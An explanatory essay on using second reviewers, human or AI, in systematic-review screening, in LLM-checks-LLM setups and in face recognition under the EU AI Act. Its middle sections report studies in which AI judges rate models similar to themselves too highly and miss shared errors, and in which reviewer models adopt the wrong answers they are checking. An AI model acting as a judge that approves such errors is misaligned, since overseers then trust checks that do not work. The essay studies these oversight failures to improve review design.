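A model can do the second screener's job well even if it's a worse screener than the person it replaces. *AI as a second reviewer* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that GPT-4o found 80% of relevant studies, a smaller share than a single volunteer found in the Cochrane trial. If the model's misses were independent of the first screener's, it would still find 80% of the 5.4 studies that a lone screener misses. That is 4.3 studies, almost as many as a second person finds. If the model tended to miss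 the same studies as the first screener and found only half of the 5.4, the review would lose 2.7 studies, compared with 1.0 with two human screeners.

The usual comparison leaves out this overlap. *Generative pretrained transformer models can function as highly reliable second screeners* (Vembye, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT models as replacements for the second person, against a benchmark based on typical human screening performance. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* concludes that models match the 86.6% sensitivity of a single human screener but have lower specificity.

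*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* comes closer to measuring the overlap, because the researchers combined the verdicts of models and people. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 23 Cochrane reviews. In a sample of 800 records, the best model found every relevant study and the best person found 77.5%. Sixty-six combinations of a model with a person or another model missed no relevant studies in that sample. The researchers then ran the most successful models and prompts on the full search results, 119,695 records, where sensitivity ranged from 75.6% to 100%. On the full results, even the most precise of the 66 combinations kept about six irrelevant records for each relevant one.

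Results elsewhere vary just as widely. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models with human decisions on 11,389 records from five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90–100% of eligible studies, while Qwen 2.5 discarded the most records and found 77–89%. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* pooled six studies and found 73% sensitivity and 99% specificity. A model that discards almost all irrelevant papers saves the most reading, but a second screener working in parallel should keep doubtful papers, since a person will read them anyway.

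Models have much more trouble finding the last few studies than the first. *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* had GPT-5 rank 144,120 abstracts from 25 Cochrane reviews by how likely they were to qualify. The top 15% contained 79% of the papers reporting a study's main results, but reviewers working down the ranking would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find all of them. This is a strong argument against letting a model exclude abstracts that no person has read, but a weaker one against using a model alongside a person, who might have found the low-ranked papers without help.

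Most of these tests used published reviews, so a model's training text may have included the answers. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare this to a student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper. A model that recognises the studies in a well-known review may do worse on a new question.

### Why agreement with people can mislead

Researchers usually score a model against the decisions of two human screeners, and those decisions contain mistakes. Suppose a review has 40 relevant studies, of which two people find 39. Two models each find 36 of the 40, but only the first finds the study that both people missed. Scored against the people's decisions, the first model gets 35 of 39, or 90%, and the study they missed counts as a false alarm. The second model gets 36 of 39, or 92%, so it scores higher even though it would add less to the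 human team.

*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* shows how much the choice of standard can matter. The researchers applied GPT-4o to a living systematic review, which its team updates as new studies appear.

| Search | Records | Sensitivity against people's abstract decisions | Sensitivity against final selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 11,939 | 91% | 100% |
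| First update | 167 | 100% | 100% |
| Second update | 334 | 58% | 100% |

In the original review, with a specificity of about 89%, the model discarded 25 papers that people had kept for full-text reading, but none of them made the final selection. The low score in the second update also came entirely from papers that people later rejected. (The 100% figures for the updates are weak evidence, because the precision reported there implies only one or two included studies in each.)

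*ReviewGenie* reports similar evidence. A blind second review of 24 abstracts that people had kept and a GPT model had discarded upheld the model's decision every time. But the model and the people disagreed on 497 of the 1,027 records, so the second review covered only a small part of the disagreement.

Checking disagreements also can't uncover a study that the model and the people all discarded. Nobody reads its full text, so it isn't in the final selection, and a model can reach 100% sensitivity against that selection despite missing it. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* reports that when several models all agreed, their verdicts differed from the human reference on only 46 of 2,049 records, and only two of those were relevant papers that the models had discarded. For 1,647 of the records, however, the reference was one person's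 decision. If that person missed relevant studies at a rate similar to that in the Cochrane trial, some of the models' apparent successes could be mistakes that the person also made.

Percentage agreement is an even poorer test, because most records are irrelevant. *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, a review protocol, lets a model do the initial screening once it agrees with two people on at least 98% of a batch of 300 abstracts. If only six of the 300 were relevant, a model that rejected every abstract would pass. Even if the model found all six, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

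A low error rate among discarded papers can mislead in the same way. For *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, Claude Sonnet 5 screened 436 records alone and discarded 339. The review team later checked 100 of the discards and found two mistakes. That 2% error rate implies about seven wrongly discarded papers among the 339, though the true number could be about 20 because the sample was small. Losing that many could matter, since the model passed only 89 papers to the next stage.

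### How often a missed study changes the conclusion

A missed study matters only if including it would have changed the review's conclusion. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites only two earlier studies that checked this. One found that single screening substantially changed the results in 3 of 6 screenings, and the other found no change. Waffenschmidt et al. report that in the four screenings by experienced reviewers, the missed studies made little or no difference to the meta-analyses. Seven screenings are far too few to estimate how often a conclusion changes, but they show that it sometimes does.

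The arithmetic of a meta-analysis explains why some reviews are more vulnerable. If a team misses one study, and the other studies keep their relative weights, the pooled result is wrong by:

> weight of the missed study × (its result − the average result of the others)

Suppose the missed study found a benefit 10 percentage points smaller than the others did. Leaving it out would exaggerate the benefit by 0.25 points in a review of 40 equally weighted studies and by two points in a review of five. A two-point error could be enough to make a useless treatment look worthwhile.

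Screeners are more likely to miss a relevant study in a large review, but missing one usually matters less. If the chance of missing each study is independent, a lone screener misses at least one of 40 relevant studies almost every time, and two screeners do so 64% of the time. With five relevant studies, a lone screener misses at least one 51% of the time, and two screeners 12%. The second screener therefore keeps about four in ten small reviews from missing any study, and in a small review missing even one can do real damage.

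For rare harms, one study may contain nearly all the evidence. Suppose ten trials of a drug include three cases of liver failure, all in the same trial. A review that misses that trial will report no cases, even if it finds the other nine. At the Cochrane trial's average rates, the chance of missing it is about 13% with one screener and 2.5% with two. The risk may be higher if the abstract doesn't mention the liver failures. Adding a model that reads the same abstract would not help much, because it would lack the same information.

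The main drawback of a second screener is the time it takes. The reviewers in *ReviewGenie* averaged 3.5 minutes per record. At that speed, a second person would spend about 290 hours on 5,000 records, or 67 hours for each extra relevant study. That is very little work to find a trial that reveals a common drug damages the liver, but a lot to add one more trial to a pool of 40 that agree.

### What Cochrane and its partners allow

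*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out a joint policy for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for the result, must keep AI under human oversight, and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements.

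The four organisations also support RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), which gives more detailed recommendations. Cochrane lists the five categories in the March 2026 version, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". Flemyng and Lenkewitz put any use of AI in screening in the middle category, "requires validation within the review", which means authors must test the tool on their own review before relying on it. Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, adds that experts haven't agreed on what counts as "good enough".

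This policy does not rule out a model as second screener, but it does not approve the practice in general. The position statement mentions the idea only for rapid reviews, which often have a single screener because decision-makers need an answer quickly. Adding a model to such a review provides a second check. If the model screens in parallel with the person, it can only increase the number of relevant studies kept, as long as the person stays as careful as before. A full review that replaces its second person with a model loses that person's 4.4 unique catches and depends on the model to make up for them.

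Supporters of replacing the second human screener with a model can reasonably point out that a second person is expensive and makes mistakes. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) proposes that one person screen every record, a model trained for that particular review screen them again, and a person settle the disagreements. This keeps human judgement where the two differ. The hours saved could go into searching more databases, which might find more relevant studies than a second reading of the same records.

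One argument against replacing the second screener with a model is that such models have not been tested enough. A small review has too few relevant studies for a convincing test. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, a model screened 370 records with a sensitivity of 86%, but the confidence interval ran from 65% to 97%. The model mostly missed studies whose abstracts described the methods or patients unclearly, which are probably hard for people to screen too.

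If every team screened with the same model, their reviews could also all miss the same kinds of study. When different people screen for different reviews, a study that one team misses will probably turn up in another team's review.

Cochrane is testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, on 10 to 15 updates of its own reviews and expects results in late 2026. Gartlehner writes in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that the study will count errors and measure their effect on the meta-analyses. He also discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge. The study will drop a tool if its screening sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. A result like the 86% above would pass both tests, so remaining in the study won't prove that a tool can replace a person.

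A separate study should measure the overlap directly. In *Detecting false exclusions in single-reviewer literature screening by using AI tools*, Affengruber, Kleijnen and Gartlehner (2026) plan to run four AI tools on decisions that single screeners made for two published reviews and count how many of the wrongly excluded studies each tool recovers.

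## Using one language model to check another

The reviewer of a language model's work may be the same model in a fresh session, a different model or a more capable one. It may also have documents or test results that the first model lacked. These add new evidence about the work, whereas the same model in a fresh session mostly repeats its first judgement. A different or more capable model adds more than a fresh session but less than new evidence, because it may judge the same evidence differently. How often it does so depends on how many mistakes the two models share. Researchers first studied shared mistakes in programs written by people.

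### Separately written programs

The classic test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, in which separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe that experiment and repeat it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. In the original, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more. A version failed a case if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs differed from a reference program's. Members of the research team later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

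Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models in total, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the next million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different agents and languages didn't reliably prevent this. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same cases. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agents. Many programs took the same shortcut. They needed the smallest circle enclosing three points, but they computed the circle through all three, which can be larger.

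When Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio of programs, majority voting still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average was about 173. The worst trio still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

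### Measuring the errors that models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Excluding correct answers keeps two models from looking similar merely because both are usually right. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In another set, covering 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

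Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably agree more than a third of the time too. But the measure is relevant to review, because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer as the model it is checking will probably approve it, while one that would have given a different wrong answer may at least notice the disagreement. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it shared the mistake.

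Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option. It compares the models' agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

> CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

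Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA is 0.137 / 0.347, or about 0.39. A value of zero means the models agree no more often than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues found that CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, tends to rise as models become more capable. They also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

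Studies of newer models mostly find shared errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models, so using another company's model did not obviously make errors more independent. Leading models shared fewer errors with open-weight models, which anyone can download, than with one another. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, found that switching model family did help. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

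These correlations greatly reduce the value of a large panel. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

> effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* had an average correlation of 0.36 with one another, so they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still did better than any single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

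In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), models checked long pieces of work against lists of requirements, and their errors had much less in common. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If "overlap" means the proportion of two models' combined errors that both made, two independent judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by 18%, so these models may have been close to independent. One reason is that they differed in strictness. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements.

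But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which also studied scoring against written criteria, found that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of model built for such decisions. So a correlation measured on one task is a poor guide to the correlation on another.

### A fresh session or a different model

The simplest model reviewer is the same model in a new session, without the conversation in which it produced the work. There's some reason to expect this to help. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui, in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when these appeared to come from elsewhere.

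However, a fresh session doesn't change the model's training or the facts available to it. If every copy of a model misses the same 20% of errors, even ten passes can't catch more than 80%. Each extra pass tends to find fewer errors than the one before, because earlier passes have already removed the easy ones.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared review in a fresh session with review by a different model. Song used 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean, each containing five planted errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the work in 900 sessions.

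Reviewing the work in a new session made little difference. Song scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the work, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Claude reviewed the work a second time in the original session, it scored only 21.7%.

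A second review seemed to help more when it came from a different model. Song ran each review in its own session and counted the planted errors that at least one of the two reviews found. One GPT-5.4 review failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers 145 errors.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
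| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of these errors, Claude alone found 21, and GPT-5.4 alone found 29. Together they found 85 errors, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent.

The mixed pair's 14-point lead over two Claude reviews is statistically significant, but its 4-point lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews isn't. The mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, and less because the two models differ. Song acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

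The paper is a single-author preprint, and Song openly acknowledges its weaknesses. The Claude reviews exist only as transcriptions, without the model's original output. Song discarded one batch of Claude's self-reviews because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.

Song also made the comparison retrospectively, and the results depended heavily on which runs it included. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The headline figures, 56.7% and 42.7%, are the highest in each range.

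The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched each reviewer's comments to Korean descriptions of the planted errors, partly by keyword. In the main run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so Claude may have found errors it got no credit for.

### A more capable reviewer

A stronger model that reviews a weaker model's answers will usually improve them, but it might have done better by answering the questions itself. Zhang and Shrestha (2026) tested for this in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* by collecting three answers to every question. Two models each answered alone, and then one of them read the other's answer and either kept or corrected it. By their standard, the review adds something only if the final answers are more accurate than those of the better model working alone.

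This test covered 48 pairs of open-weight models on questions in mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. Each model reviewed the other's answers, giving 96 combinations. In mathematics, a review by Qwen3-8B raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's answers by 33.2 percentage points, but Qwen alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the reviewed answers. Only 9 of the 96 combinations outperformed the stronger model alone, and in 8 of those 9 the reviewer was the weaker model.

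The main problem was that reviewers tended to adopt the answer they read. On questions that the first model got wrong but a stronger reviewer could solve alone, the reviewed answer was right only 40% of the time. With weaker reviewers, it was right 17% of the time. One question was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, which requires counting the primes up to 31. Llama stopped at 29 and answered 10. Qwen correctly answered 11 when working alone, but as a reviewer it copied Llama's list and agreed with 10, even though it had been told the solution might be wrong. Radiologists who saw an AI system's output before giving their own opinion made similar mistakes.

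Getting two separate answers and choosing between them worked better than review. A small statistical program that made this choice was 1.2 points more accurate than the better model alone, while review was on average 3.0 points less accurate with the stronger model as reviewer and 1.6 points less accurate with the weaker one. Choosing cost 1.9 times as much as using the better model alone, and review cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much. Always picking a correct answer when there was one would have gained 7.6 points, so the program missed most of the possible benefit.

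The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters and nearly always answered without extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for the most capable models. The reviewers also had to write a final answer, but a reviewer that only flags doubtful work for someone else could be useful even if it can't supply the right answer.

The costs may also differ for long tasks. Reading and rewriting a short answer takes about as much work as answering the question. But a coding agent may spend an hour on a change that a stronger model could read in a minute, and using the stronger model for the whole job might be far more expensive than using it only for review. In that case, it makes sense to compare the reviewed work with whatever else the same money would buy, including more attempts by the cheaper model.

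### Sources and tests

A reviewer can also have facts that the work doesn't contain. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared model judges that could see the document behind an answer with judges that couldn't. It used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good answers passed and the share of bad answers flagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The document mattered more than the choice of judge, as the worst judge with it scored 0.775 and the best judge without it scored 0.587. In a separate test, a Gemini model with the document had an F1 score of 0.336, compared with 0.217 for Claude Opus without it.

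Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, show how a source check and a model's judgement can complement each other. They built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the text, and the fourth checks that the text is consistent. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first agent had finished, then tried two ways of detecting the changes. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

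| Point in the chain | GPT-4o | Number comparison | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first agent | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| After the last agent | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

After the first agent, 25.7% of the errors were caught only by the program (97.7 − 72.0) and 5.8% only by GPT-4o (97.7 − 91.9). The combined rate of 97.7% is almost exactly what two independent checks would produce, which is much better than most pairs of model judges do. But the program had access to the reference answers, so its result is an upper limit on what a source check could achieve. A real source check would first have to find the right passage in a filing.

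Both checks caught less at the end of the chain, because later agents had turned the raw figures into percentages and then into prose. A false cost figure is easy to look up, but a sentence about "cost headwinds" based on it is much harder to check.

Testing code also provides new evidence, because running a program can reveal behaviour that neither model noticed when reading it. But if a model misreads a specification and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests may contain the same misreading. Many of the agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment used the wrong circle, and their programs would have passed a test based on the same shortcut.

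### Finding an error and fixing it

A reviewer's objection improves the work only if somebody makes the right correction. In Singh and Pawar's chain of agents, automatic gates compared the numbers at each handoff and passed corrections to the next agent. The gates intervened 266 times, almost always correctly. In 87 of those cases, the next agent dropped the false figure but didn't use the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

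A later check may add little to an earlier one. Measured separately, the three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, but together they caught 76.9%, which is 1.5 percentage points more than the first gate caught alone. The paper attributes this gain to the third gate, but by its own figures it is the combined gain from the second and third gates, so the third gate added at most 1.5 points.

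Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the checking method, since 16.2% of the errors survived with gates throughout the chain, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end. Part of this gap comes from the design, because no agent remained to correct the errors that the final check reported.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examines how models revise their answers after reviewing their own work or debating with other models. It covers 14 combinations of model, task and method, using older models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a model changed an answer, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time. The study counts any changed answer as a "detection", so some of these changes may have been accidental.

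A high rate of wrong revisions doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, because the answers being replaced may already be wrong. On competition mathematics problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% during debate. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of changes replaced a correct answer. That figure is hard to reconcile with the drop in accuracy of the smallest model they tested, from 42% to 33% during debate.

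*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) separated finding errors from correcting them more clearly, in a pilot on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them. Three reviewers then examined the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the criticism and had one chance to revise.

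| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 41 | 18 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 52% |

The weakest reviewer, Llama, changed none of the final answers but doubled the number of tokens used (the units of text that companies charge for). The reviewer that was the same model as the one answering rejected the most wrong answers, 41, but only 9 of those rejections led to a correct answer, compared with 12 of 27 for gpt-oss-20b.

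Same-model review also did less damage than it could have. It rejected 18 correct answers, but Gemini kept its answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, Gemini changed its correct answer to a wrong one. A model that revised its answers more often after criticism would have lost more correct answers.

The 12-point gain from review by gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 6-point lead over same-model review could be. All the answers were numbers, and the reviewers saw only the end of each long solution. Sixteen percent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and were counted as acceptances. By Zhang and Shrestha's standard, the gain shows that review added something only if gpt-oss-20b would have solved fewer than 64 of the problems on its own.

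### Catching more by rejecting more

A reviewer that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so a high catch rate may just mean the reviewer is strict. In Tanveer's pilot, the same-model reviewer caught 85% of the wrong answers and gpt-oss-20b caught 56%, but the same-model reviewer also rejected far more correct answers.

Strictness explains only part of the difference. Of the answers gpt-oss-20b passed, 21 were wrong and 51 were correct. If it had rejected more of these at random until it caught 41 wrong answers in total, as the same-model reviewer did, it would have had to reject two-thirds of them, raising its false alarms to 35. The same-model reviewer had 18, so it was stricter but also had some ability to tell which of the answers gpt-oss-20b passed were wrong.

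Tanveer recommends choosing reviewers whose rejections are usually right over those that detect the most errors. This makes sense when a rejection sends the work back to a model that may spoil a correct answer, but it's less obvious when a rejection only stops the work. The same-model reviewer would then stop 14 more wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b but raise 17 more false alarms. That is better overall if a missed error does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a false alarm, and in many processes it does far more.

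Being strict can also make a reviewer look useful when it has little evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges that couldn't see the source document still caught 69% to 75% of the errors in one test. But their F1 scores imply that only about one flag in eight or nine was correct, so someone would still have to check the source to find out which flags were right.

### Comparing three checks by cost

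This example uses invented figures to compare three checks a team might add to a model reviewer. The team has 1,000 code changes, 100 of which contain an error. The existing reviewer catches 60 of these and misses 40. The costs below include the time people spend on false alarms.

| Added check | Errors caught on its own | Unique catches | Total cost | Cost per unique catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
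| Second pass by the same model | 60 | 6 | $200 | $33 |
| Review by a different model | 55 | 14 | $310 | $22 |
| Deterministic test | 25 | 12 | $90 | $7.50 |

The second pass has the highest catch rate but adds the fewest new errors, because it mostly finds what the first pass already found. The test catches the fewest errors on its own, but nearly half of them are new, and each new one costs much less to find than one found by either model.

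The check that costs least per error caught isn't always the best choice. The different model prevents two more errors than the test and costs $220 more, so if the team can add only one check, the model is the better choice when an escaped error costs more than $110.

The team could also add both the test and the different model. Suppose the test would also find 5 of the different model's 14 unique catches. With the test in place, the different model adds only 9, at about $34 each, so it's worth adding if an escaped error costs more than that. The two checks together leave 19 errors. If a second pass by the original model found 2 of those, each would cost $100.

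## Requiring two people to confirm a face recognition match

For some uses of face recognition, the European Union's AI Act prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. When the software picks out the wrong person, that person bears most of the loss but had no say in how carefully the match was checked. A software team can choose its own checks by cost because it bears much of the loss when they fail.

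### How a search produces convincing false matches

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. A passport gate compares the traveller's face only with the passport photo. A police search compares one picture, often a still from a security camera, with every photograph in a database and returns the people with the highest scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, the search can still return whoever looks most like them.

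A larger database contains more lookalikes. The expected number of false matches in one search is:

> expected false matches = number of photographs of other people × false match rate

The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly counts as a match. If a database holds 10 million photographs and the rate is one in a million, each search would produce about 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 false matches, whereas a passport gate with the same software would accept one impostor in a million. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate for modern systems below one in a million on the kind of images that governments use, but it may be much higher for a blurred still from a security camera.

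In this example, the software selects the ten people out of ten million whom it rates most similar to the culprit, so a person will often find them similar too. A human reviewer can notice scars, marks or tattoos that the software ignores. But people are much worse at matching strangers' faces than familiar ones. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person's error rate is 10–30% in standard tests with unfamiliar faces.

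Choosing from a list of candidates seems harder than judging one pair. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, forensic examiners, who compare faces professionally, scored 90% on a difficult test with pairs of images and 69% on a test modelled on the candidate lists that passport officers see. Students scored 82% and 46%.

Edakoth and colleagues tested how well people catch the software's mistakes. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces chosen using four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs, nine of which were false matches, without seeing the algorithm's result. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer of those that would survive a stricter threshold. Tightening the false match rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand removes 99% of the false matches but leaves the ones people are worst at catching. This is the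 positive covariance described earlier, since the false matches that the software rates as most similar also tend to fool people.

Trained reviewers would probably do better than the volunteers, and the experiment used the most similar pairs at each threshold. The volunteers also performed differently with algorithms of comparable accuracy, so the choice of software affects how much a human check can add.

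### What Article 14(5) requires

*Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the AI Act's provisions on human oversight, sets out the two-person rule in paragraph 5. An organisation using a remote biometric identification system may not take an action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

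"Remote" means the system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The European Commission gives the example of comparing a picture from a security camera with an indexed database of pictures from the internet. The rule doesn't cover systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as passport gates.

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Because the exception depends on a law, a police force can't decide for itself that a second check is too much trouble. But a country that passes such a law can remove the requirement in law enforcement, where a false match may lead to prison. The rest of Article 14 still applies, including the requirement that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias.

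The requirement isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the rules on high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification.

Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, a system already in use before the rules apply generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A public authority that installs a system in 2027 might therefore not need a second verifier for about three years.

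### Whether two people make two separate checks

Suppose, with invented figures, that an organisation runs 100 searches. The top candidate is the culprit in 50 of them and an innocent lookalike in the other 50. Each verifier confirms 80% of the culprits and 20% of the lookalikes.

| Who checks the match | Culprits confirmed | Innocent people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 40 | 10 |
| Two people with independent errors | 32 | 2 |
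| Two people, the second always agreeing with the first | 40 | 10 |

Since both people must confirm a match, a second person working independently spares eight innocent people but also rejects eight culprits. If the second person always defers to the first, the organisation pays for two checks and gets the results of one, though its records would still show two people's confirmations.

The best-known experiment on combining face examiners' judgements suggests that a second opinion can improve accuracy a good deal. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 difficult pairs of images to 57 forensic examiners, several other groups of people and four algorithms. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher similarity rating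 than a randomly chosen pair showing two different people. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

The median forensic examiner scored 0.93, the median student 0.68 and the best algorithm 0.96. Averaging several examiners' ratings gave substantially better results than using one examiner's. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm worked better than combining two examiners.

*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, examined when such combinations fail. It used the ratings that 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, had given to 84 pairs of faces. Pairing people of similar ability usually helped, but the benefit shrank as the gap between them grew. The same was true of pairing a person with an algorithm. The algorithm alone scored 0.947, and adding a person improved the result if that person's own score was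 no more than about 0.092 lower. Most people who scored below that range made the combined result worse than the algorithm's alone.

These experiments support having more than one judgement, but they don't test the EU's rule. The researchers averaged independent ratings, so a confident "different people" could outweigh a hesitant "same person". Article 14(5) instead requires both people to confirm the match. A poor second verifier therefore can't reinstate a false match that the first rejected, but may reject many correct ones. The law's requirement that verifiers be competent and trained still matters, because the second must be able to recognise a lookalike that the first missed.

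The bigger problem is that verifiers may know the answer they're expected to reach. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues ran three experiments in which people compared faces with help from a highly accurate system. People who saw only its yes-or-no verdict became more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Those who saw a similarity score were equally accurate overall. The system made no errors on these faces, but no participant matched its accuracy, even after seeing its answers.

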